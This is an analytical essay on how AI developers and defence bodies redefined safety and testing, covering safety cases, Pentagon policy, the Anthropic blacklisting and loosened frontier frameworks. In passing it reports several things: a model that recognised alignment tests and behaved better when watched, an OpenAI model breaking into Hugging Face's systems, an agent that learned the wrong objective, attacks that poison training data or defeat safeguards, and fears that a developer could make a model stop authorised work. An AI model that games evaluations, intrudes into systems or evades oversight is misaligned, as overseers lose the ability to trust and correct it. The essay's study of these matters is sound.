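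To a safety engineer, a system is safe if the remaining risk to people, the environment and important assets is tolerable given what the system is for. Khlaaf and West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, a model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence that it can identify a military target.

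Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers have given engineering terms new meanings. "Safety" in AI often means either alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals that people intend, or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Red-teaming has also changed meaning. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to find out whether its defenders notice and respond. In AI, testers prompt a model until it produces something harmful, and developers use the results to adjust its safeguards. Khlaaf and West think the nearest engineering term is boundary testing or stress testing. They add that such tests cannot support a safety claim unless the testers know where the system will operate.

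They also blame the new vocabulary for a change in politics. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things, including reliable power plants, and not by "hand-wringing about safety". The authors point out that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. They think Vance could dismiss safety so easily because AI researchers had already separated the word from reliability. They may be right, but a politician who wanted less regulation could have said the same thing under any definition of safety.

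Other researchers disagree about whether AI safety should follow engineering usage. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, shares the view that engineers can judge safety only in the context of use. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) grants that many technical projects in AI safety are safety engineering, but argues that defining the field that way would exclude work that belongs in it.

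Claim 2 is much stronger for the reliability of military AI than for misuse, because the word "replaced" implies that there was an earlier method. Military procurement had one, the Department of Defense's system safety standard, which requires hazard ratings that a general capability test does not produce. Safety engineers had much less to offer on the misuse of commercial models, so capability evaluations had little, if anything, to replace there. The nuclear safety goals left out sabotage, and Khlaaf and West themselves say that misuse is not a hazard in the traditional engineering sense.

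The authors do not reject capability evaluations altogether. They accept that applying systematic safety thinking to them can be constructive, and cite a hazard analysis framework for code-writing models that Khlaaf and several colleagues published in 2022.

### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Safety cases are the authors' main example of a redefined term. They object to Google DeepMind's plan to derive its target from a safety case, and to Anthropic's "affirmative case", which would support, for example, the claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". An engineer cannot verify that claim without a definition of catastrophe and a permitted probability.

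Khlaaf and West warn that the familiar term "safety case" could mislead a "duty holder", the defence term for a person responsible for managing a risk. The duty holder might assume that the developer had done what an aircraft manufacturer does, and approve the system. Khlaaf and West give no example of this happening.

People who promoted safety cases for AI did not set out to weaken them. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues defined "safety case" much as engineers do. Marie Buhl and colleagues used a similar definition and cited the British Ministry of Defence. Both groups justified using safety cases by their record in other industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, made safety cases part of its research that year. Its researchers have since published templates for particular arguments, such as that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks.

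*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviewed this work from the engineers' side and found serious faults in it. Its main objection is that Clymer's group concentrated on the decision to release a model, whereas engineers build a safety case from the start of a design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe because its designers reduced the risk at every stage, and testing it without a crash provides only part of the evidence. A developer that examines a finished model and finds nothing wrong has a much weaker argument for its safety.

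The York researchers also found errors in how individual arguments were constructed. One template supported the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no reasoning to connect the two. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, although safety cases belong to a style of regulation that prefers flexible arguments to fixed rules. They also thought the phrase "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers, because safety and security have historically been separate fields.

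Much of this supports Khlaaf and West. But Feakins and colleagues conclude that developers should fix the method, and they credit the AI researchers with rigorous testing. They suggest that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels could become a counterpart to Safety Integrity Levels if the industry agreed on standards for each hazard. That is generous to the developers, because their levels don't specify how often a protection may fail, whereas a Safety Integrity Level does.

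Their own example shows how hard the repair would be. They sketch a safety case for a frontier model that covers two hazards, help with CBRN weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The case divides the controls for each hazard between development, deployment and the period after release, so an auditor could check many more decisions than in a test before launch. But its top-level goal, that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is very close to the wording Khlaaf and West criticise in Anthropic's policy, and it likewise has no probability attached.

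The two groups also differ over who should accept the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues would have regulators, users and developers agree on how much risk is tolerable. The "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. If the risk owner is the developer, a commercial company again makes the final judgement. Khlaaf and West had already raised a similar objection to an earlier proposal by Ibrahim Habli, one of the York authors, and other colleagues. They said it lacked concrete thresholds and left "AI advisors" to decide what risk was acceptable.

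Some AI safety researchers would rather not have safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because he thinks the safety case format makes people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is the purpose of a proper safety case. They share his worry about bad safety cases, which only confirm a decision someone has already made. Engineers call these "paper safety".

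### Putting probabilities on harms that have never happened

Khlaaf and West want thresholds with numbers. How reasonable this is depends on which risk the number would describe.

Testers can count failures when a military tool has one defined task. If the tool gets through n representative trials without an error, they can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 error-free trials, and 0.01% would take about 30,000. This is expensive but possible. Making the trials representative is difficult, because the enemy may behave in ways that the testers didn't include.

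Engineers cannot run such trials for catastrophes. They usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the harm is the end of humanity, the severity seems to be infinite, so even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk and no system could pass. Counting only the eight billion people now alive makes the severity finite. A one in a billion chance of extinction then gives an expected toll of eight deaths, and a one in a million chance gives 8,000. The first might be tolerable and the second might not, but no existing test can tell the two probabilities apart.

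Feakins and colleagues recommend applying ALARP to AI, the British rule that operators must reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The rule does not require an absolute limit, but someone still has to estimate how much risk each precaution removes.

Khlaaf and West would instead leave such harms out. They call claims about dangerous capabilities "speculative" and say that safety frameworks cannot use them because nobody can verify them. According to the AI Now Institute's list of press coverage, Khlaaf repeated the point to CNN in September 2026, saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable. This is a fair objection to many predictions of human extinction, but it was always weaker against thresholds for particular tasks, since a tester can check whether a model can break into a computer.

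The word "speculative" no longer fits cyber capabilities. The paper did not single them out, but they were among the dangers that frontier safety frameworks covered, and by 2026 an OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" well before the intruder reached Hugging Face's data. If she is right, that strengthens the case that harm depends on a model's surroundings as well as the model itself, but it does not make the capability speculative.

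### Claim 3: defence bodies accept weaker tests because of an arms race

Khlaaf and West cite two kinds of evidence for this claim. The first is newspaper articles and interviews in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others urge the United States or democracies in general to keep their lead in AI. The second is official practice, and their main example is Task Force Lima, a Department of Defense group that was supposed to produce a framework for evaluating generative AI. The group adopted what Khlaaf and West call a capabilities-evaluation approach, and its work ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

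Both kinds of evidence are relevant, but neither shows that competition with China led defence officials to accept weaker tests. The authors quote no official who accepted one for that reason. Officials might have chosen capability evaluations for more mundane reasons, such as the lack of a ready-made standard for a general-purpose model. The paper also contains a counterexample. Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, warned in 2023 that commercial language models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

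Another of their examples, the UK AI Security Institute, fits the claim poorly. The institute belongs to Britain's science and technology department, and its safety case work deals with the dangers that advanced models might pose. An army needs a different test to find out whether a model translates Arabic correctly. Khlaaf and West list the institute beside Task Force Lima and so combine two questions that need separate evidence.

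They also attribute the arms-race argument to a single group, "AI technologists", which includes both companies and AI safety organisations. The organisations did not all hold this view. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, took a position close to the paper's own. It argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* that unreliable and dangerous AI is worth nothing to a country, even one competing with rivals, and compared an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the plane.

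### Claim 4: the race produces the weakness it was meant to prevent

The paper's subtitle calls the outcome a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Advocates of rapid adoption warn that the United States will fall behind China. To prevent this, the armed forces accept AI that would fail an ordinary engineering review. The AI then makes mistakes or gives an enemy a way in, and the country becomes weaker because it acted on the warning.

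Anton Leicht uses "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a different sense. His *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* responds to a March 2025 strategy paper that predicted security agencies would take a leading role in AI. He argues that such predictions help bring about what they predict. Companies hope for defence contracts, and safety advocates hope that a security argument will persuade Republicans. Others then adapt their proposals to the policy they expect, until it arrives. Leicht's prophecy, that AI will become a security matter, can come true even if every military system works perfectly, whereas Khlaaf and West's depends on the systems failing.

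They give two sets of reasons to expect failure, the first of which concerns security. Researchers have shown that an attacker can plant misleading material in the public data used to train models, extract part of a commercial model through its ordinary interface, and write prompts that defeat the safeguards of several models. Armed forces that use the same models as the commercial market inherit these weaknesses.

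The second concerns accuracy, and their evidence comes mainly from Gaza. They cite press reports that the Israeli army used commercial models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although language models performed poorly in Arabic. The army also reportedly estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals, and so missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off. Errors of this kind accumulate when one system passes its output to another. If transcription, translation and name matching are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

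This is good evidence that armies use unreliable AI, but it does not show that the developers' redefinition of safety caused this. Khlaaf and West do not report that Israeli officers relied on a frontier safety framework or mistook a capability evaluation for an engineering one, and an army at war has its own reasons to hurry. The prophecy also requires the United States to become weaker relative to China. The paper has no data on the reliability of Chinese military AI, and Khlaaf and West say only that weaker standards "may be" what puts the United States at a disadvantage.

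They also decline to compare AI with the people it would replace. They argue that an average human error rate is a misleading limit because models fail differently and less predictably than humans. But a commander who rejects an imperfect model will often rely on a tired analyst instead. Without an error rate for the analyst, the commander cannot tell which choice puts fewer civilians at risk.

By 2026 the US military was using such models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Palantir's Maven platform. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI might propose targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

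Analysts disagree about whether the main fault lies with the technology or the people supervising it. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) examines the use of AI in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran and concludes that "the primary failure is not technological". The paper argues that armies formally keep a human in the loop, but that pressure and excessive trust in the machine make this check ineffective.

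In a statement on Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with the Pentagon, Khlaaf argues first that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting under any degree of oversight. She adds that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable to advise human operators.

That last step holds only if the operators catch few errors. Suppose that 10 out of 100 recommended targets are wrong. Careful reviewers who catch eight of them leave two, while hurried reviewers who catch one leave nine, almost as many as with no review. The dispute therefore depends partly on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which an army could measure. Khlaaf also says that generative models are often only about 50% accurate, but she doesn't say at which task, and by her own reasoning an error rate means little unless the task is specified.

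Khlaaf and West make the broader technical claim that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks unlike those in their training data. As a blanket statement, this is hard to reconcile with what AI agents did in other companies' computer systems in 2026, but it is still a good reason to test a model under the conditions in which soldiers will use it.

### Claim 5: military standards set precedents for civilian ones

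Khlaaf and West finally argue that if armed forces become used to inaccurate AI, policing, border control and energy companies may come to accept it too. They word this cautiously, saying that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones "and vice versa". Even so, they offer very little support for the claim, citing a set of slides that Steven Lapsley, a standards manager at the British Ministry of Defence, presented at a workshop in October 2018.

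Those slides are titled "NATO use of civil standards", which describes movement in the opposite direction. In another talk at the same workshop, *The Journey from Managing Standards to Standardization Management* (2018), Lapsley explicitly stated the ministry's policy of using civil standards wherever practicable and military standards only where necessary. Similarly, a US Department of Defense guide tells staff to consider existing non-government standards before military ones.

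Standards sometimes move from military to civilian use. NATO's July 2018 standardisation rules, *AAP-03, Edition K, Version 1*, cover both the adoption of outside standards and the transfer of NATO standards to civil bodies. The DSP Journal, a magazine of the US defence standardisation programme, ran an article on the "first-ever" transfer of a NATO standard to a civil body. The same issue reported that NATO had adopted an international civil standard for systems engineering. ANSI, the American national standards institute, has described civil drone specialists who were considering using NATO standards. Still, the stated preference in both countries is for armed forces to adopt civilian standards.

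The history of safety engineering fits this preference. Starr wrote his risk criteria for commercial power stations. According to figures cited by Feakins and colleagues, safety cases began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard graphical notation. If AI safety practices also spread from civilian to military use, weak civilian rules would be more likely to weaken military ones than the reverse.

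Even if the claim is true, it covers only the spread of low standards from military AI to civilian infrastructure. Khlaaf and West do not argue that governments will loosen thresholds for commercial models after adopting them. Their paper has no data on how public thresholds change after adoption, so anyone who predicts such loosening needs other evidence.

### A more direct route to weak civilian rules

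Civilian rules can weaken without any military precedent. A Lawfare commentary on the G7, the group of large advanced economies, observed that its members had scaled back their talk of AI safety "in favor of prosperity-focused messaging". Gilad Abiri, a law professor, gives a fuller alternative explanation in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), arguing that politicians and companies use the arms race directly against civilian regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for their reasoning that a country must give up safety oversight to win.

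His evidence that people make this argument is better than the paper's evidence for claim 5. Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Its supporters said the United States would otherwise lose the race. The argument was influential but not decisive, since the moratorium did not become law.

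Abiri then asks whether the sacrifice would achieve its own aim, which he says depends on three assumptions. The first is that a burst of speed gives a country a durable lead. He counters that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation seriously slows innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and says that environmental standards created the carmakers Tesla and BYD. This reply is less convincing, because a review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That suggests regulation does companies little harm, but not that it speeds them up.

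The third assumption is that deregulation makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that it reduces security, in the near term by encouraging disinformation and cyberattacks, in the medium term by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and in the long term by leading countries to deploy systems they cannot control. He takes this sequence from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate.

Abiri agrees with Khlaaf and West that the race makes countries less secure, but for a different reason. They think the AI is unreliable, whereas he worries mostly about AI that works well enough to be dangerous, and the later dangers he describes are of the kind they call speculative. His article therefore supports their conclusion about the arms-race argument but does not confirm their explanation.

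If he is right that rivals can match an American model within months, a rule that binds only American companies may delay the spread of a dangerous capability by no more than those months, unless other governments adopt the same rule.

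## 2025 and 2026: how defence and security bodies changed their testing of AI

In April 2025, Khlaaf and West argued that defence bodies were accepting weaker tests because of an arms race with China, but they could not quote an official who had given that reason. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, came close to giving it in writing. By March he had blacklisted Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on military AI than he did.

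### What the Pentagon required before 2025

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has long tested new systems through verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job where soldiers will use it, without unacceptable risk. In a 2023 announcement, it said it required "extensive testing, reviews and management oversight" before approving any weapon. These requirements were in addition to its system safety standard, whose matrix determines who signs for each hazard.

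Autonomous weapons also come under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". With some exemptions, it requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ so much that the first approval no longer covers it. For example, a drone approved for attacking radar stations in open desert would probably need another review before the army used it against lorries in a town.

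These rules specify who must approve a weapon and when, but let the officials involved decide what failure rate is tolerable. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it was meant to give commanders and project managers a "green light" by giving them a clear procedure to follow. Outsiders could not see how strictly officials applied that procedure. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions to the department about this, with little result.

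The directive also doesn't cover most of the uses that worry Khlaaf and West. A language model that translates phone calls, or ranks targets for an officer to choose from, does not select and engage targets by itself. It therefore falls outside the definition and doesn't need the senior review, even if the officer accepts nearly all of its suggestions.

The general testing rules suit language models badly for reasons unrelated to China, as *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, which worked reasonably well because engineers could trace the explicit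 rules in the software. They cannot do this with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers learned from data. The same testing rule would therefore provide less assurance about a language model than about a missile battery.

### Task Force Lima, the test office and the 2025 contracts

Task Force Lima, the department's group for evaluating generative AI, lasted from August 2023 to December 2024, when the Artificial Intelligence Rapid Capabilities Cell succeeded it. Khlaaf and West think that ordinary military testing would easily have exposed the risks of the models in these pilots. It might have, but "easily" seems too strong because neural networks are difficult to inspect. They also complain that the new cell had published little about how it would conduct tests. Neither body repealed an existing rule, so the written standard was unchanged. Without published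 test records, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilots skipped parts of that standard.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 46 staff, about half the previous number. Congress had created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether major weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The legal duty to test remained the same, so the cuts too loosened no written standard. But a smaller office can examine fewer programmes, so it is more likely to miss skipped steps.

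The department was already using commercial models by then. The military first used Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI made similar agreements that summer. The contracts did not change the testing rules, but they raised an issue that had not come up under those rules. AI companies attach conditions to the use of their models, and a condition stricter than the law also restricts the military.

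### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a memorandum from Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "therefore speed wins". He considered the risks of "imperfect alignment" smaller than those of "not moving fast enough". He referred to adversaries and an "AI arms race" but did not name China.

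Several of his instructions affect testing. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth also wanted the department to eliminate "blockers" to test and evaluation, among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle, although read literally the instruction could mean removing whatever delays tests. Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development* quotes him as saying "we are blowing up these barriers" about a similar list in a speech.

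Hegseth loosened the written standard in an unusual way. He gave a board the power to set aside any internal rule, apparently including Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not law. He did not raise a permitted failure rate or delete a test. How much risk this adds depends on which waivers the board grants.

He also told the department to get the newest models to its users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves little time to test a model properly, and testers have to start again with each new one. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 300 error-free trials, or ten a day, and showing one below 0.01% takes 30,000, or 1,000 a day. Each trial also needs a known correct answer.

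Hegseth's staff would measure how quickly projects deployed AI, how much people used it and how it affected missions. Future funding would depend mainly on use and effect. Officials could count errors under "mission impact", but the memorandum does not require it. The same approach covers a chatbot for three million employees and a project on AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where mistakes could be far more serious.

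The memorandum is much better evidence for claim 3 than anything in Khlaaf and West's paper, because a senior official explicitly accepted more risk on account of a race. It does not support the part of the claim about developers' methods, because Hegseth did not adopt a frontier safety framework or argue that capability evaluations could replace military testing. He wanted less delay from testing of any kind, and models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Developers had helped to popularise the idea of a race, but the government was loosening its own rules and trying to loosen the developers' too.

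### The argument that delay is also dangerous

Defence officials have a serious case for moving quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI. If a tool would save soldiers' lives, more soldiers die each month that testing delays it. Hegseth also expected the department to learn more from operators' feedback within days than from a long review before anyone used the system. Even CNAS, whose paper is largely a warning, calls the urgency of American policy appropriate.

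Suppose a tool would prevent ten deaths a month but cause three through its errors, a net saving of seven lives. Six more months of testing would reduce the deaths it causes to one a month. The delay would lead to 42 more deaths, and the improved tool would then save two more lives a month, so it would take 21 months of use to make up for the delay. The army may have replaced the tool by then, so Hegseth would be right to field it now. If the tool prevented only four deaths a month and still caused three, the same delay would lead to six more deaths, which the improved tool would make up for in three months.

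The department can't tell which of these situations it faces without a rough idea of how often the tool fails. It can get that only by testing the tool or by using it and counting the failures. Counting failures in use is reasonable for office software, but failures in targeting may harm civilians who had no part in the decision.

NATO adopted some of the same reasoning. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a plan, which the alliance summarised at its 2025 summit, for members to bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. According to the summary, members would accept "some acquisition and procedural risks" as part of rapid adoption. Kraus reads this as greater tolerance of risk from AI. That seems fair, although the quoted words refer to the risks of buying quickly and do not lower the standard for how well the technologies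 must work.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. It ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its autonomous weapons policy. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to protect troops and allies if the new version compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

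NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline for the update. The department does not appear to have announced a new version since, so it should still be judged by the 2023 text, and its written standard for autonomous weapons is unchanged unless the board has waived parts of it. An update would not necessarily loosen that standard. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for revising the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. A broader definition could bring more systems under senior review.

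Meanwhile, Congress has been adding requirements. CNAS explains that the defence act for 2026 requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and set up a senior committee on advanced AI. The intelligence agencies must write standards for testing models before they acquire them, including commercial models for classified work. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are statutory. But the department will write its own framework and could make it undemanding.

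A Senate committee later approved more specific rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* attributes the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's changes. The House version of the bill covers many of the same issues in less detail and defers more to the Pentagon. It is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the Senate's rules.

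### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not agree. It wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and months of negotiation failed.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these measures and describes the record behind the government's justification for them as "slim."

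Two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The department can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

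Khlaaf and West describe developers who loosen standards and armed forces that follow them. In this case, Anthropic wanted the tighter limit and gave an engineering reason, that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The department punished it for refusing to give way. Anthropic is still not a model of military safety engineering, because Central Command used Claude in combat and Anthropic's limit banned two uses without setting a measured failure rate for the uses it allowed. One company's refusal is also weak evidence about how others will act. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on 28 February, the day after the first measures against Anthropic.

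The department's argument is awkwardly similar to claim 1. Khlaaf and West object to private companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, objects to a supplier controlling lawful military uses of its technology, because commanders then can't be sure that the technology will be available. The appeals court also treated balancing the risks from a new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility. Starr would have agreed that a supplier should not make the final decision. But he wanted society to decide after hearing the technical evidence, and a contract clause that one official imposes by memorandum falls well short of that.

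Reliability came up in court mainly as a reason to exclude Anthropic. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In his majority opinion, Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. He also thought the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

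The second fear concerns Anthropic in particular, but the first applies to any large language model, including those of the companies that accepted the department's terms. If unpredictability is a good reason to remove Claude from military systems, it is also a good reason to test its replacements thoroughly. The January strategy makes such testing harder. The dispute did not change the testing rules, but it removed a private restriction on use.

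### Misalignment in defence systems

Khlaaf and West tend to treat alignment as a distraction from reliability, whereas CNAS treats misalignment as a separate way for a military system to fail. An unreliable system pursues the right objective badly, while a misaligned one has learned the wrong objective. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. The agent performed perfectly in training, but when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and ran to the right. It had learned to run right, which in training had always led to the coin.

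A more capable version of this agent would only have reached the wrong place faster. Similarly, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things might become more dangerous as it improves. CNAS thinks such faults are more likely to surface in war, where conditions change quickly and the enemy is trying to deceive the system. Commercial training may add to the problem. Developers mostly teach their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces need a model to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and help with the use of force, and to do these things only when authorised.

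Testing is also harder if the model can recognise a test. In some of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. The calculation that 300 clean trials show an error rate below 1% holds only if the model behaves in the field as it did in the trials. If it behaves better under observation, the true rate could be much higher, and even 30,000 trials of the same kind would not reveal it. This problem affects Khlaaf and West's preferred methods as well as Hegseth's 30-day schedule.

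CNAS recommends worst-case exercises in which a red team gets the same access as a model, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and tries to do harm without triggering the safeguards. It also suggests that agencies buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model can check another and a fault in one does not affect everything. Excluding Anthropic leaves the department with fewer suppliers to choose from.

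For claim 4, the paper provides a plausible mechanism but little direct evidence. The fatal accidents it cites involved Patriot batteries, which ran conventional software, and its examples of misaligned language models come from laboratory experiments and ordinary commercial work. CNAS acknowledges that misalignment had so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment, and it traces no failure in service to the pilots, the staff cuts or the January strategy. Classification would hide many such failures, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the systems work. It is also too early to tell whether the new approach has made the United States weaker relative to China, whose army is adopting language models too.

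### The renamed institutes in Britain and the United States

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A few months later the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both mainly study how commercial models could help people do dangerous things, so a change in their work doesn't directly affect the reliability of military AI.

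The British institute narrowed its remit. Kraus notes that in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation, but it later announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The American centre took on the new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an odd task for a testing body, because the same staff may have to measure the dangers of American models and defend their makers against foreign rules.

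Both institutes kept testing for national-security risks. CNAS describes the American centre as a key part of the government's evaluation of such risks in frontier models, and recommends that it also cover alignment, including models' capacity for strategic deception. Neither institute had a binding safety threshold in 2025, so the change of name could not have loosened one. A company could still release a model that did badly in their tests, and the limits that applied were those in the company's own framework.

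## 2025 and 2026: what developers changed in their thresholds

Khlaaf and West argued in April 2025 that developers' thresholds were looser than those of other industries, but they did not show that any developer had loosened its own. Seven of the twelve developers with frontier safety frameworks revised them between April 2025 and July 2026. Zhu compared the texts and found that most of these revisions loosened more commitments than they tightened.

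As of September 2026, the latest versions of the developers' frameworks were OpenAI's second (April 2025), Google DeepMind's 3.1 and Meta's second (both April 2026), xAI's of 30 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its framework.

The developers loosened their texts in five main ways:

| What changed | Developer and date | Earlier text | Later text |
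|---|---|---|---|
| A number disappeared | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| A verb became weaker | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| A consequence disappeared | Anthropic, February 2026 | "we will delete model weights" | No equivalent |
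| A competitor's conduct began to count | OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without them |
| A commitment moved to another document | Anthropic, February 2026 | Plans for independent security audits, in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed", in a separate compliance framework |

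### Lost numbers and weaker verbs

Google DeepMind narrowed its threshold for models that speed up AI research and removed a numerical example from it. Version 2.0 covered a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, and compares progress with unspecified "historical rates".

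Suppose AI advanced by an average of 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024, but by 15 a year towards the end. A rate of 20 would probably have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording. Under the later wording, Google DeepMind could use the most recent years as its baseline, and if it still required a doubling, the rate would have to reach 30.

The removal of "can" probably matters more, because the doubling was only an example. Version 2.0 covered any model able to cause such an acceleration, while version 3.0 covers a model only once someone has used it to cause one. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, and past use is indeed easier to establish than ability. But a developer that recognises a threshold only after the acceleration has happened has no time to prepare safeguards.

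The same revision made other parts of the framework vaguer. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". It also removed a list of the information it would use to monitor models after release.

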